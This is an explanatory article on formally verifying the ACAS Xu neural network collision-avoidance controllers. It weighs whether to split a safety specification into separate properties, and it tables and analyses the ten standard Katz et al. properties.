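# Splitting a safety specification into several properties to verify a neural network controller: the ACAS Xu case

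## The ACAS Xu networks and what it means to verify one

A neural network controller is a program, learned from data instead of written by hand, that takes in measurements and outputs an instruction. Verifying one means proving that its outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated range, whereas testing checks only the inputs tried. A controller's safety specification, which states everything it must and must not do, usually contains many demands, so people who verify controllers tend to split it into several properties and prove each one separately.

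The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks against ten properties. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call ACAS Xu the oldest benchmark in the field. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, still uses it.

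### What ACAS Xu does

Large commercial aircraft already have to carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is the member for unmanned aircraft. About once a second it takes sensor readings on a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) means that no turn is needed. Weak left and weak right call for a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, strong left and strong right for a turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities:

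| Symbol | Quantity | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
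| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five |

Both angles are measured counter-clockwise and range from −π to π. A positive θ therefore means the intruder is on the left, and a ψ close to π or −π means the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The previous advisory is included to keep successive advisories consistent, since an aircraft that turns left and then right may not get out of the way.

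The designers computed the rules for choosing an advisory instead of writing them by hand. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities, and used dynamic programming to score each advisory in each situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the resulting lookup table first took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which still need over 2 GB. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version that would run on existing ones, and they thought anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

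### Forty-five networks in place of one table

A neural network that computes nearly the same scores from the same seven quantities can replace the table, and the aircraft then has to store only the network's parameters. Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried this first with a single network in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It had 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

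The single large network was also slow. It took about 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders in the second between advisories. The remedy was to split the training data by previous advisory and by the time τ, and train a small network on each piece. The previous advisory has five possible values and τ has nine in the table: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. This gives 45 networks, each about a fiftieth the size of the large one. Only one runs in any given situation, which brings the running time back to that of the table, and all 45 together fit in under 3 MB.

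Katz and colleagues write N(x,y) for the network for the x-th previous advisory and the y-th value of τ. They number the advisories in the order COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. So N(1,1) is the network for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0 seconds, and N(2,3) is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 5 seconds.

With τ and the previous advisory fixed, five quantities remain, and these are the five inputs of every network. The five outputs are the scores of the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. (The 2018 paper by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen uses the opposite convention, in which the highest score wins.)

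Between inputs and outputs lie six hidden layers with 300 units in all. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If a unit's sum is positive, the unit passes it on unchanged and counts as active; if the sum is negative, the unit outputs 0 and counts as inactive. Without this step, the six layers would reduce to one linear formula. The network is instead linear only within separate regions of the input space, one for each pattern of active and inactive units that can occur, and its slope changes at the borders between them.

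These networks are early prototypes, not the fielded system. Katz and colleagues describe them that way, as does the title of Bak and Tran's *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). The actual system follows DO-386, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), published by the aviation standards body RTCA. The standard covers climbing and descending as well as turning, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021), whereas the 45 networks can only advise turns. RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026) pairs the standard with a US Federal Aviation Administration order on detect-and-avoid equipment, signed in February 2026. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) calls the networks an alternative design for the controller. A theorem about N(1,1) therefore applies to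 that alternative design and does not certify any system an operator can buy.

### Why simulation is not enough

The networks did well in simulation. In 1.5 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the single large network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. Julian and colleagues later simulated 10 million encounters with the 45 small networks and an updated table, and the probabilities were almost equal, at 1.45 in 10,000 for the networks and 1.47 for the table.

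Figures like these are good evidence about average performance but poor evidence that a particular kind of mistake never happens, because a simulation covers only finitely many encounters, as Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. This matters less for the table, which has finitely many entries. If an input falls between two of them, the system can use the nearest, so checking all 120 million situations would show everything the table can advise. A network computes new scores for every combination of real numbers. Even if one checked a grid with 1,000 values for each of the five inputs, which would have 10^15 points, the network could still make a mistake between two neighbouring points.

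### Properties, queries and answers

A verifier is a program that handles the whole region at once. The question it settles has a standard form, which Cordeiro and colleagues write roughly as follows, with f for the network:

for every input x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

The precondition P defines a region of inputs, and the outputs must satisfy the postcondition Q everywhere on that region. An ACAS Xu property also needs a scope, the list of networks it applies to. For example, one of the ten properties concerns an intruder that is close, directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its postcondition is that COC does not have the lowest score.

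A verifier checks the negation of the property, which is that some input x satisfies P(x) but violates Q(f(x)). If such an input exists, the answer is SAT ("satisfiable"), and the verifier returns the input as a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT, and the property holds. If the verifier reaches its time limit with neither a counterexample nor a proof, the result is a timeout, and the property remains open.

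A network with two hidden units is small enough to do by hand. Take one input x and one output y, with

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Katz and colleagues use this network as their running example. Its output y is the absolute value of its input x, so their statement that the output always equals the input is true only when x is not negative. If the precondition is that x lies between −1 and 2, and the postcondition is y ≤ 2, the query is whether some x in that range gives y > 2.

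Each unit is either active or inactive, which makes four cases. If the first is active and the second inactive, x is at least 0 and y = x, so a violation would need x > 2. If the first is inactive and the second active, x is at most 0 and y = −x, so a violation would need x < −2. The precondition excludes both. The units can be both active or both inactive only at x = 0, where y is 0. No case contains a violation, so the answer is UNSAT, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs that the precondition allows.

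If we keep the precondition but change the postcondition to y ≥ 0.01, the query becomes whether some x in the range gives y < 0.01. In the first case, where y = x, the input x = 0.005 gives y = 0.005, so the answer is SAT and x = 0.005 is the counterexample. Testing could easily have missed the violations, because they all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, less than one percent of the range. A hundred random test inputs would all miss that strip about half the time.

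On the real networks, a counterexample is five numbers instead of one. The tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing properties, checks the property about the oncoming intruder on N(1,7). The verifier finds a violation with the intruder 1,800 feet away and almost dead ahead, the two aircraft flying towards each other at 980 and 960 feet per second. This isn't necessarily a fault in the network, because N(1,7) is for aircraft that will keep their vertical separation for another 60 seconds, and Katz and colleagues had excluded it from the property's scope. SAT means that the network breaks the property as written, and a person has to decide which of the two is at fault.

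### Why verification is hard

Two units made four cases, and n units make up to 2^n. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has up to about 2 × 10^90 cases, far too many to check one by one.

Pushing whole intervals through the network takes less computation. In the toy example, x between −1 and 2 puts the first unit between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 3. This range is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2, because the intervals don't capture that the two units can never both be large. *Static Analysis of Neural Networks* (Urban, 2020) gives a slightly larger example with the same problem. Plain intervals place its two outputs between 0 and 10 and between −4 and 4, and because these ranges overlap, they don't show which output is larger. Carrying the formulas along with the intervals narrows the ranges to 2 to 8 and −1 to 1, which proves that the first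 output is always larger.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, combines such bounds with case-splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. The search starts from trial values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and repairs the violations one at a time. The program splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a unit only when that unit has needed repair several times. Each split tightens the bounds on other units, which often shows that a unit can only be active or only inactive. The researchers often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled the rest.

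No such technique removes the difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Showing that the problem is in NP is the easy half of the proof, because running the network once is enough to check a candidate input.

The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a classic problem in logic that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. The proof turns the clauses into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

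1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values for all n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. (A further gadget keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast method for every network query would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT, and for every other problem in NP.

Unless P = NP, then, the running time of any verifier that always gives a correct answer grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network in the worst case. Many queries are much easier, and the difficulty depends heavily on the precondition. If the toy property covered only x between 0.5 and 2, the first unit would always be active and the second always inactive, leaving one linear case instead of four. A smaller region usually leaves fewer units undecided, so the size of the region a property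 covers affects whether anyone can prove it.

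## Deciding whether to split: what a single property would have to say

Properties are easier to prove over smaller regions, but many small proofs may not together show that the controller is safe. A single property that covered everything would avoid this problem. ACAS Xu has three obvious candidates: the network agrees with the lookup table, the aircraft never collide, or the network meets every requirement on a list.

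### Agreement with the lookup table

The networks replace the table, so it seems natural to require the same advice from them. With T for the table, the property would be:

for every input x: the network's advisory at x is T(x)

The difficulty starts with inputs that aren't in the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes tables with 41 distances, 39 values for each of the two angles, 12 for each speed and 10 for τ, which makes nearly 90 million entries for each previous advisory. Almost every input still falls between entries.

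Because the system uses the nearest entry, each entry applies to a small box of inputs, and the advisory can change only at the boundaries between boxes. A network's advisory changes wherever its two lowest scores cross, and training does not align these crossings with the box boundaries. Even a very accurate network would therefore break the property in thin strips near where the advisory changes. Requiring agreement only at the entries avoids this but leaves the space between them unchecked. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding every input, before it reaches the network, to a grid that includes the table's entries. A finite number of checks is then enough, but they apply only to the network combined with the rounding step.

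The existing networks don't match the table even at its entries. Boniol and colleagues tested one network for each previous advisory, and these networks matched the table on 92 to 99 percent of the entries that give COC but only 57 to 70 percent of those that give a turn. Part of the gap may come from a difference between tables, since the one that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen described in 2018 had only 120 million entries. Either way, a verifier would return SAT, and the counterexample could be anything from a weak turn in place of a strong one to a missed alert.

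Requiring the network to agree with the table also treats the table as correct by definition. The network must then copy any fault in the table, and any improvement on the table counts as a violation. Katz and colleagues say such improvements can happen because the network's scores vary continuously. Boniol and colleagues compress the table exactly instead of using networks, which guarantees agreement, but they still check the result against separate operational properties.

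Some engineers use the table as the whole specification, but they change the controller to make this work. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run a network on every table entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a small second table. When the system runs, it checks the second table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. Their networks got at least 97 percent of the entries right, and the second table corrects the rest. They tested this on two simplified open-source systems, one of which fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second.

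This guarantee holds only at the table's entries. An earlier version of the method, which Christensen and colleagues also describe, covered the space between them by dividing it into 304,000 boxes. A verifier checked whether the network agreed with the table in each box, and the system stored the table's advice for every box where the verifier could not confirm this. That study was limited to τ = 0 and one speed for each aircraft.

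### No collisions

"The aircraft never collide" is closer to what people want from the system, but it is a closed-loop property, which concerns the network and the aircraft's motion together over time rather than the network alone. An open-loop property concerns a single run of the network, which only produces scores and doesn't include any aircraft motion.

To state it, one has to add how quickly the ownship turns, how far both aircraft travel before the next advisory, and what the intruder might do. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of such a theorem for the version of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend. In words, it is roughly this:

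if the encounter starts in a safe region, then after any number of rounds of advisory, acceleration and motion, there has been no collision

In each round, the system either keeps the current advisory or issues a new one that passes a safety test. The proofs also depend on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts.

A related property, which *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) calls "safeability", does fit a single run. A state is safeable if some advisory can still prevent a collision from there. The property is that in a safeable state, the system never issues an advisory that leads to a state that isn't safeable. If an encounter starts in a safeable state, each advisory keeps it in one, so by induction the aircraft never collide.

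However, someone must first work out which states are safeable, and that depends on how aircraft move. The single property therefore requires two pieces of work, one on the network's output in each state and one on the motion. Julian and Kochenderfer completed both for simplified systems, but *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted in 2020 that nobody had such a proof for the 45 networks from every starting position.

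The designers of ACAS X wanted the system to prevent collisions and to give few needless alerts. Even a complete proof of "never collide" would cover only the first goal. A system that ordered a turn whenever it detected another aircraft might never cause a collision, but it would alert too often for anyone to want to fly with it.

### Every requirement joined by "and"

The remaining candidate is a list. Take the ten ACAS Xu properties and join them:

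for every input x: (if P₁(x), then Q₁(f(x))) and … and (if P₁₀(x), then Q₁₀(f(x)))

This is logically sound. If all ten apply to a network, the joined property holds exactly when the ten hold separately.

If the ten properties are combined into one, the verifier looks for an input that breaks at least one of them, and it can stop as soon as it finds one. Checking that input against each property shows which ones it breaks, but not whether the others hold. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved six of the ten properties on every network in scope, found counterexamples to two, and ran out of time on at least one network for the other two. A single verdict would have been "violated", without showing that six properties had been fully proved or that the researchers later judged the violations of one property to be acceptable behaviour.

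The ten properties also differ in scope. Some apply to all or nearly all of the 45 networks, and others to only one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the usual format for queries, can refer to only one network at a time. Even the joined property would therefore need a separate query for each network.

Joining the properties into one is still useful for summarizing whether a network is safe. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) counts an ACAS Xu network as safe only if it satisfies every constraint that applies to it.

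### Four reasons to split

Since the joined and separate forms are logically equivalent, the case for splitting has to be practical. It consists of four claims, which are easy to run together:

1. Separation of concerns: people can think about one demand, and take responsibility for it, without settling all the others.
2. Ease of understanding: a reader can judge more reliably whether a short property is what the designers meant.
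3. Easier proofs: a verifier can settle several small queries when one large query would defeat it.
4. Incremental construction: engineers can add or correct one property and keep their work on the rest.

Any of these can be true without the others. One of the ten properties is that N(1,9), the network for τ = 100 seconds, never advises a strong turn. This property deals with one concern and takes one line to write, but it covers almost the whole input space, and the verifier ran out of time on it. Conversely, cutting a region into a thousand boxes may speed up a proof, but it doesn't make the requirement easier to understand.

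There is little evidence that splitting a specification makes it easier to understand. Spichkova (2014), in *Human Factors of Formal Methods*, argues that decomposition keeps formal specifications readable and helps people find contradictions and omissions before they attempt a proof. She adds that just numbering the formulas makes a large specification much easier to discuss with other experts. These claims are plausible, but her paper is a short outline of a method and includes no experiment with readers.

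Mathematics offers an argument for incremental construction. In *The Effective Arrangement of Logical Systems*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considers a theorem whose proof relies on a lemma. If someone finds a mistake in the lemma's proof and can repair it, the rest of the theorem's proof still holds. Dijkstra thought this reason enough to state a lemma separately even if the proof uses it only once.

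### Separation of concerns

The phrase "separation of concerns" also goes back to Dijkstra. In an August 1974 note, *On the role of scientific thought*, he described a habit he considered characteristic of all intelligent thinking: studying one aspect of a subject in depth and in isolation, while knowing that it is only one aspect. For example, a program has to be correct and should be efficient, but one can study its correctness today and its efficiency another day. He called this "the separation of concerns" and conceded that concerns can't be separated perfectly.

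The hard part is choosing which aspects to study in isolation. Dijkstra calls this the crucial choice in his 1976 book *A Discipline of Programming*, as quoted in University of Washington course slides. A poor choice produces parts that nobody can think about separately.

Requirements engineering has a similar rule. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), asks for every requirement to be "singular", meaning that it should state a single capability, characteristic, constraint or quality factor. It warns against joining clauses with words such as "and", "or" and "unless". The guide explains that if one aspect of a requirement passes and another fails, it is hard to say whether the system meets the requirement. This problem applies directly to the joined ACAS Xu property. INCOSE adds that a requirement containing several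 thoughts is hard to assign to a part of the system and to trace back to its source.

A singular requirement may still have several conditions, so an ACAS Xu property can limit the distance, both angles and both speeds and state only one requirement. Some organisations also allow "and" to join two actions that always go together, such as putting out a lit match and disposing of it in a container.

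In a collision-avoidance controller, the concerns are mostly different ways the advice can be bad. Katz and colleagues list three aims for their properties: no unnecessary turning advisories, no inconsistent alerts within a region, and no strong alerts when τ is high. Their properties about an intruder close ahead also cover missed alerts. These concerns can conflict. A network that always advised a strong left turn would never miss an alert, but nearly all of its alerts would be needless. Christensen and colleagues note that the current version of TCAS often gives false alerts, which add to pilots' workload.

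With separate properties, different people can be responsible for different concerns. A specialist in operator workload could set the distance beyond which the network must advise COC, and someone responsible for collision risk could set the limits for close encounters. Each could review their own numbers without understanding the other's. If operators later complained of needless alerts, the engineers would know which properties to reread. The ACAS Xu work doesn't demonstrate this division of responsibility. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the properties.

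Splitting the specification does not fully separate the concerns, because the properties still share a network. Five of the ten properties apply to N(1,1), and all five depend on the same weights. If engineers retrain N(1,1) to remove a needless alert, they may introduce a missed one, and they have to redo every proof about that network. Dijkstra's lemma, by contrast, can change without affecting the rest of the argument.

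### The case against splitting

The most immediate drawback of splitting is bookkeeping. Counting only the networks within each property's scope, the ten properties make 171 property-network pairs, and someone has to record the result for each pair and the version of the network it belongs to. They also have to keep track of the scopes to avoid counterexamples like the one on N(1,7). Two of the properties share a precondition, an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower than the ownship, so anyone who corrects that distance in one has to remember to correct it in the other. The number of properties also varies between papers. Katz and colleagues define ten, Cordeiro and colleagues refer to nine, and *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* uses nine of the ten because only those fit its method.

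Requirements engineers accept this drawback and add rules to control it, though a single property would need far fewer of them. INCOSE says a set of requirements should be complete, have no conflicts or overlaps, and include each requirement only once. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard for requirements engineering, also has separate clauses for individual requirements and sets of them.

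Splitting a specification can also make people lose sight of the whole. The lookup table gives an advisory for every situation it covers, whereas someone who reads ten properties learns what the network must do in ten regions and may not notice how much lies outside them. Christensen and colleagues make a similar complaint that verification had given strong guarantees for selected properties, but nobody had used it to show that a network agrees with the whole table. Dijkstra advised people who concentrate on one aspect to stay aware of what they are temporarily ignoring, which is good advice but depends on their remembering to do it.

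Finally, splitting a specification can leave a requirement that none of the parts covers. Dijkstra's example is the IBM 650, an early computer on which a short program loop blew a fuse. The maintenance engineer could say that programmers knew about the loop and should avoid it, and the programmers could say that the manual didn't mention blown fuses. The hardware and the software each met their own specification, because nobody had decided who was responsible for keeping the fuse intact.

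ACAS Xu has a similar weakness. Suppose the system must not advise a right turn one second after advising a left turn. The two advisories come from different networks because the previous advisory has changed. A property of a single run can restrict what the second network does after a left turn, but it can't cover a sequence of runs. A list of such properties can therefore seem complete but leave out part of the requirement.

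### What practitioners do

Most published work on ACAS Xu uses separate properties. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* reports that the ten ACAS Xu properties have become standard for research on the problem. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) tests a verifier on them and gives average times for each property. This wide use is limited evidence that researchers prefer separate properties, because those who want to compare verifiers have to use the same queries as everyone else, and the standard format makes small queries the easiest to write.

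Tool designers have chosen to support splitting. In *The Vehicle Tutorial*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2023) present the ability to break a difficult specification into simpler parts as an advantage of their language. They build the property about an oncoming intruder from named definitions such as `directlyAhead` and `movingTowards`, which a reviewer can check one at a time. In *Dezyne*, van Beusekom and colleagues (2021) list separation of concerns and incrementality among the principles behind their language for industrial control software, though they work for the company that makes it.

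The usual word in neural network verification, "property", fits the same habit. Lampson (2021) explains in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* that people often call a specification a property when it describes only some aspects of a system's behaviour.

Explicit arguments for splitting are rarer. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) recommends breaking a safety requirement into specifications for individual components. According to the paper, this separates concerns and may let engineers check some components open-loop, which takes less effort, but the approach still needs case studies of complex systems.

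None of these works surveys the people who verify controllers. Their benchmarks, their tools and a few direct statements suggest that they usually prefer to split, but the work on Safety Nets shows that some aviation engineers prefer to start from the whole table.

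## Dividing the requirement: the ten ACAS Xu properties

To divide the specification for the ACAS Xu networks into properties, Katz and colleagues started from three aims: no unnecessary turns, uniform advice within each alerting region (a range of similar encounters that call for the same turn), and no strong turns when τ is high.

A verifier can't check any of these as they stand, because "unnecessary", "region" and "high" aren't defined numerically. The aim about uniform advice shows how to add numbers. Katz and colleagues drew a head-on encounter from above, for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0, and coloured each point by the best advisory for an intruder there. The drawing has large areas of a single colour, but like a simulation it covers only finitely many points. To rule out a wrong advisory between those points, one can take a box inside an area and require the same advisory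 everywhere in the box. Properties 5 and 6 in the table have this form and apply to N(1,1), the network for that situation.

Distances in the table are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The descriptions follow those of Katz and colleagues.

| No. | Description | Precondition | Postcondition | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: COC scores below a fixed threshold | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score is at most 1,500 | all 45 networks |
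| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower: COC is never the worst choice | same as property 1 | COC score is not the highest | the 36 networks whose previous advisory is a turn |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and moving towards the ownship: no COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC score is not the lowest | all except N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: no COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC score is not the lowest | all except N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
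| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | strong right has the lowest score | N(1,1) |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N(1,1) |
| 7 | Vertical separation large: never a strong turn | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ π; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | neither strong turn has the lowest score | N(1,9) |
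| 8 | Vertical separation large, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC or weak left has the lowest score | N(2,9) |
| 9 | Intruder nearby: strong left, even after weak right | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | strong left has the lowest score | N(3,3) |
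| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N(4,5) |

### How the properties relate to the aims

Katz and colleagues don't assign each property to an aim, but properties 1, 2, 6 and 10 fit the aim of avoiding unnecessary turns, and property 7 applies the aim about strong turns to the case where τ is at its highest value. The researchers describe properties 5 to 10 as checks for consistent behaviour in a specific region, so some of them serve two aims. Properties 3 and 4 are harder to place because they rule out missed alerts, which none of the three aims covers, though one can also read them as requiring that the alerting region ahead of the ownship has no holes.

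Most of the properties are much weaker than the aim behind them. Suppose a slow intruder is ten miles away and the network scores COC at 1,400, weak left at 1,000 and the other turns at 1,600. The network satisfies properties 1 and 2 because the COC score is below 1,500 and isn't the highest, but it still advises a needless weak left turn because that option has the lowest score.

The aim of ruling out strong turns also became narrower. Only two of the five networks for τ = 100 seconds have a property that rules them out. Property 7 does so over the whole input range of N(1,9), and property 8 does so over only about a thousandth of the input range of N(2,9).

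The descriptions are also broader than the preconditions. A "far" intruder is at least 12,000 feet away in property 6, 36,000 feet in property 10 and 55,947.691 feet in properties 1 and 2. A "near" intruder is 250 to 400 feet away in property 5, and a "nearby" one is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away in property 9. The description of property 8 does not indicate that the intruder must be behind the ownship, on its right and flying in nearly the same direction. In property 5, the intruder flies in almost exactly the opposite direction to the ownship and would pass 50 to 160 feet to its left if neither aircraft turned, although the description "approaching from the left" suggests that it would cross the ownship's path.

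### Cutting by region, by advisory and by network

The ten properties divide the requirement along three lines, and most of them use more than one.

Dividing the requirement by input region separates different kinds of encounter. Properties 3 and 4 both concern an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and they forbid the same advisory. In property 3 the intruder is flying towards the ownship, while in property 4 it is flying in the same direction as the ownship but at least 200 feet per second slower, so the ownship would catch up within nine seconds. An engineer can judge the two cases separately and may well want a different minimum distance for each.

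Cutting by advisory separates demands on the output. Six of the ten properties concern only the score of COC, but they constrain it in four different ways:

- Property 1 sets a ceiling on it.
- Property 2 forbids it from being the highest.
- Properties 3 and 4 forbid it from being the lowest.
- Properties 6 and 10 require it to be the lowest.

The remaining properties concern strong right, strong left, both strong turns together, and the choice between COC and weak left. Weak right does not appear in any postcondition.

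The requirement has to be split by network because the previous advisory and τ select a network and aren't inputs to it. Any condition on them therefore has to go into a property's scope. For example, property 7's precondition allows every input, and the condition that vertical separation is large appears only as the 9 in N(1,9). The condition in property 9 that the previous advisory was weak right appears only as the first 3 in N(3,3). Without its scope, property 7 would forbid strong turns on every network, and on N(1,1) it would contradict property 5, which requires a strong turn.

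### Property 3, from sentence to formula

Property 3 is short enough to follow all the way from English to logic. The sentence is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, COC does not have the lowest score. The Vehicle tutorial turns it into a formula by giving each phrase a name and a definition:

| Name | Definition |
|---|---|
| `validInput` | all five quantities lie within the ranges the network is meant for |
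| `directlyAhead` | distance between 1,500 and 1,800, direction between −0.06 and 0.06 |
| `movingTowards` | intruder's heading at least 3.10, ownship's speed at least 980, intruder's speed at least 960 |
| `minimalScore` | the score of a given advisory is lower than each of the other four |

For every input x, the property is then:

```
validInput x and directlyAhead x and movingTowards x =>
  not (minimalScore clearOfConflict x)
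```

The arrow means "implies". This line has the same structure as the English sentence, so a reader can compare the two phrase by phrase. Replacing the names with their definitions gives the full formula, in which s stands for a score:

for every valid input: if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 and v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then it is not the case that s(COC) is less than all four other scores

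Vehicle also lets users refer to an input by name, as in `x ! speed` for the ownship's speed, so they don't have to remember that speed is the fourth number. The type checker rejects any file that refers to a sixth input, since there are only five.

The definitions use physical quantities, whereas the networks don't. Before an input reaches a network, the software subtracts an average from each quantity and divides by a range, which gives numbers roughly between −0.5 and 0.7. Many verifiers expect properties in these scaled numbers. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for another verification tool, states property 3 that way:

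| Quantity | Physical range | Scaled range, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Direction of intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Heading of intruder | 3.10 to π radians | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Speed of ownship | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Speed of intruder | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

A pilot can judge whether 1,500 feet is close, but nobody can judge the equivalent normalized value, −0.3035, without converting it back to feet. If someone had mistyped it as −0.2035, which is about 7,500 feet, a reader would have no reason to be suspicious.

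Scaling the inputs explains some odd values in the physical limits. The limit of 55,947.691 feet in properties 1 and 2 is exactly 0.6 in scaled form, and the speed limits in the same properties, 1,145 and 60 feet per second, are 0.45 and −0.45. In property 3, the speeds of 980 and 960 feet per second both become 0.3. Someone probably chose round numbers on the network's scale and converted them to physical units afterwards. If so, the exact thresholds have no operational meaning, and a reviewer can reasonably question them.

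### What a reviewer can catch

The Vehicle file for property 3 fits on a page or two, and anyone with a calculator and the original definitions can check it.

The comments in the Vehicle tutorial wrongly give distance in metres and speed in metres per second, but Katz and colleagues use feet and feet per second. The verifier ignores comments, so the mistake doesn't change the result, though it can mislead readers. Read as metric, a distance of 1,500 becomes over 4,900 feet, and a speed of 980 becomes nearly three times the speed of sound. An engineer who trusted the comments and added a new condition in metres would write an incorrect property.

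The names can also be misleading. An intruder 1,000 feet in front of the ownship is directly ahead in ordinary English, but it doesn't satisfy `directlyAhead`, because that definition includes a minimum distance. Similarly, an intruder flying straight at the ownship at 500 feet per second doesn't satisfy `movingTowards`.

Property 3 covers only a small region. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so their separation falls from 1,800 to 1,500 feet in less than a sixth of a second. The system issues advice about once a second, so in most such encounters it would never compute an advisory within that range. When it did, the aircraft would be less than a second from passing each other, and even an immediate strong turn would move the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. Property 3 is therefore better understood as a test for holes in the alerting region than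 as a rule that prevents collisions.

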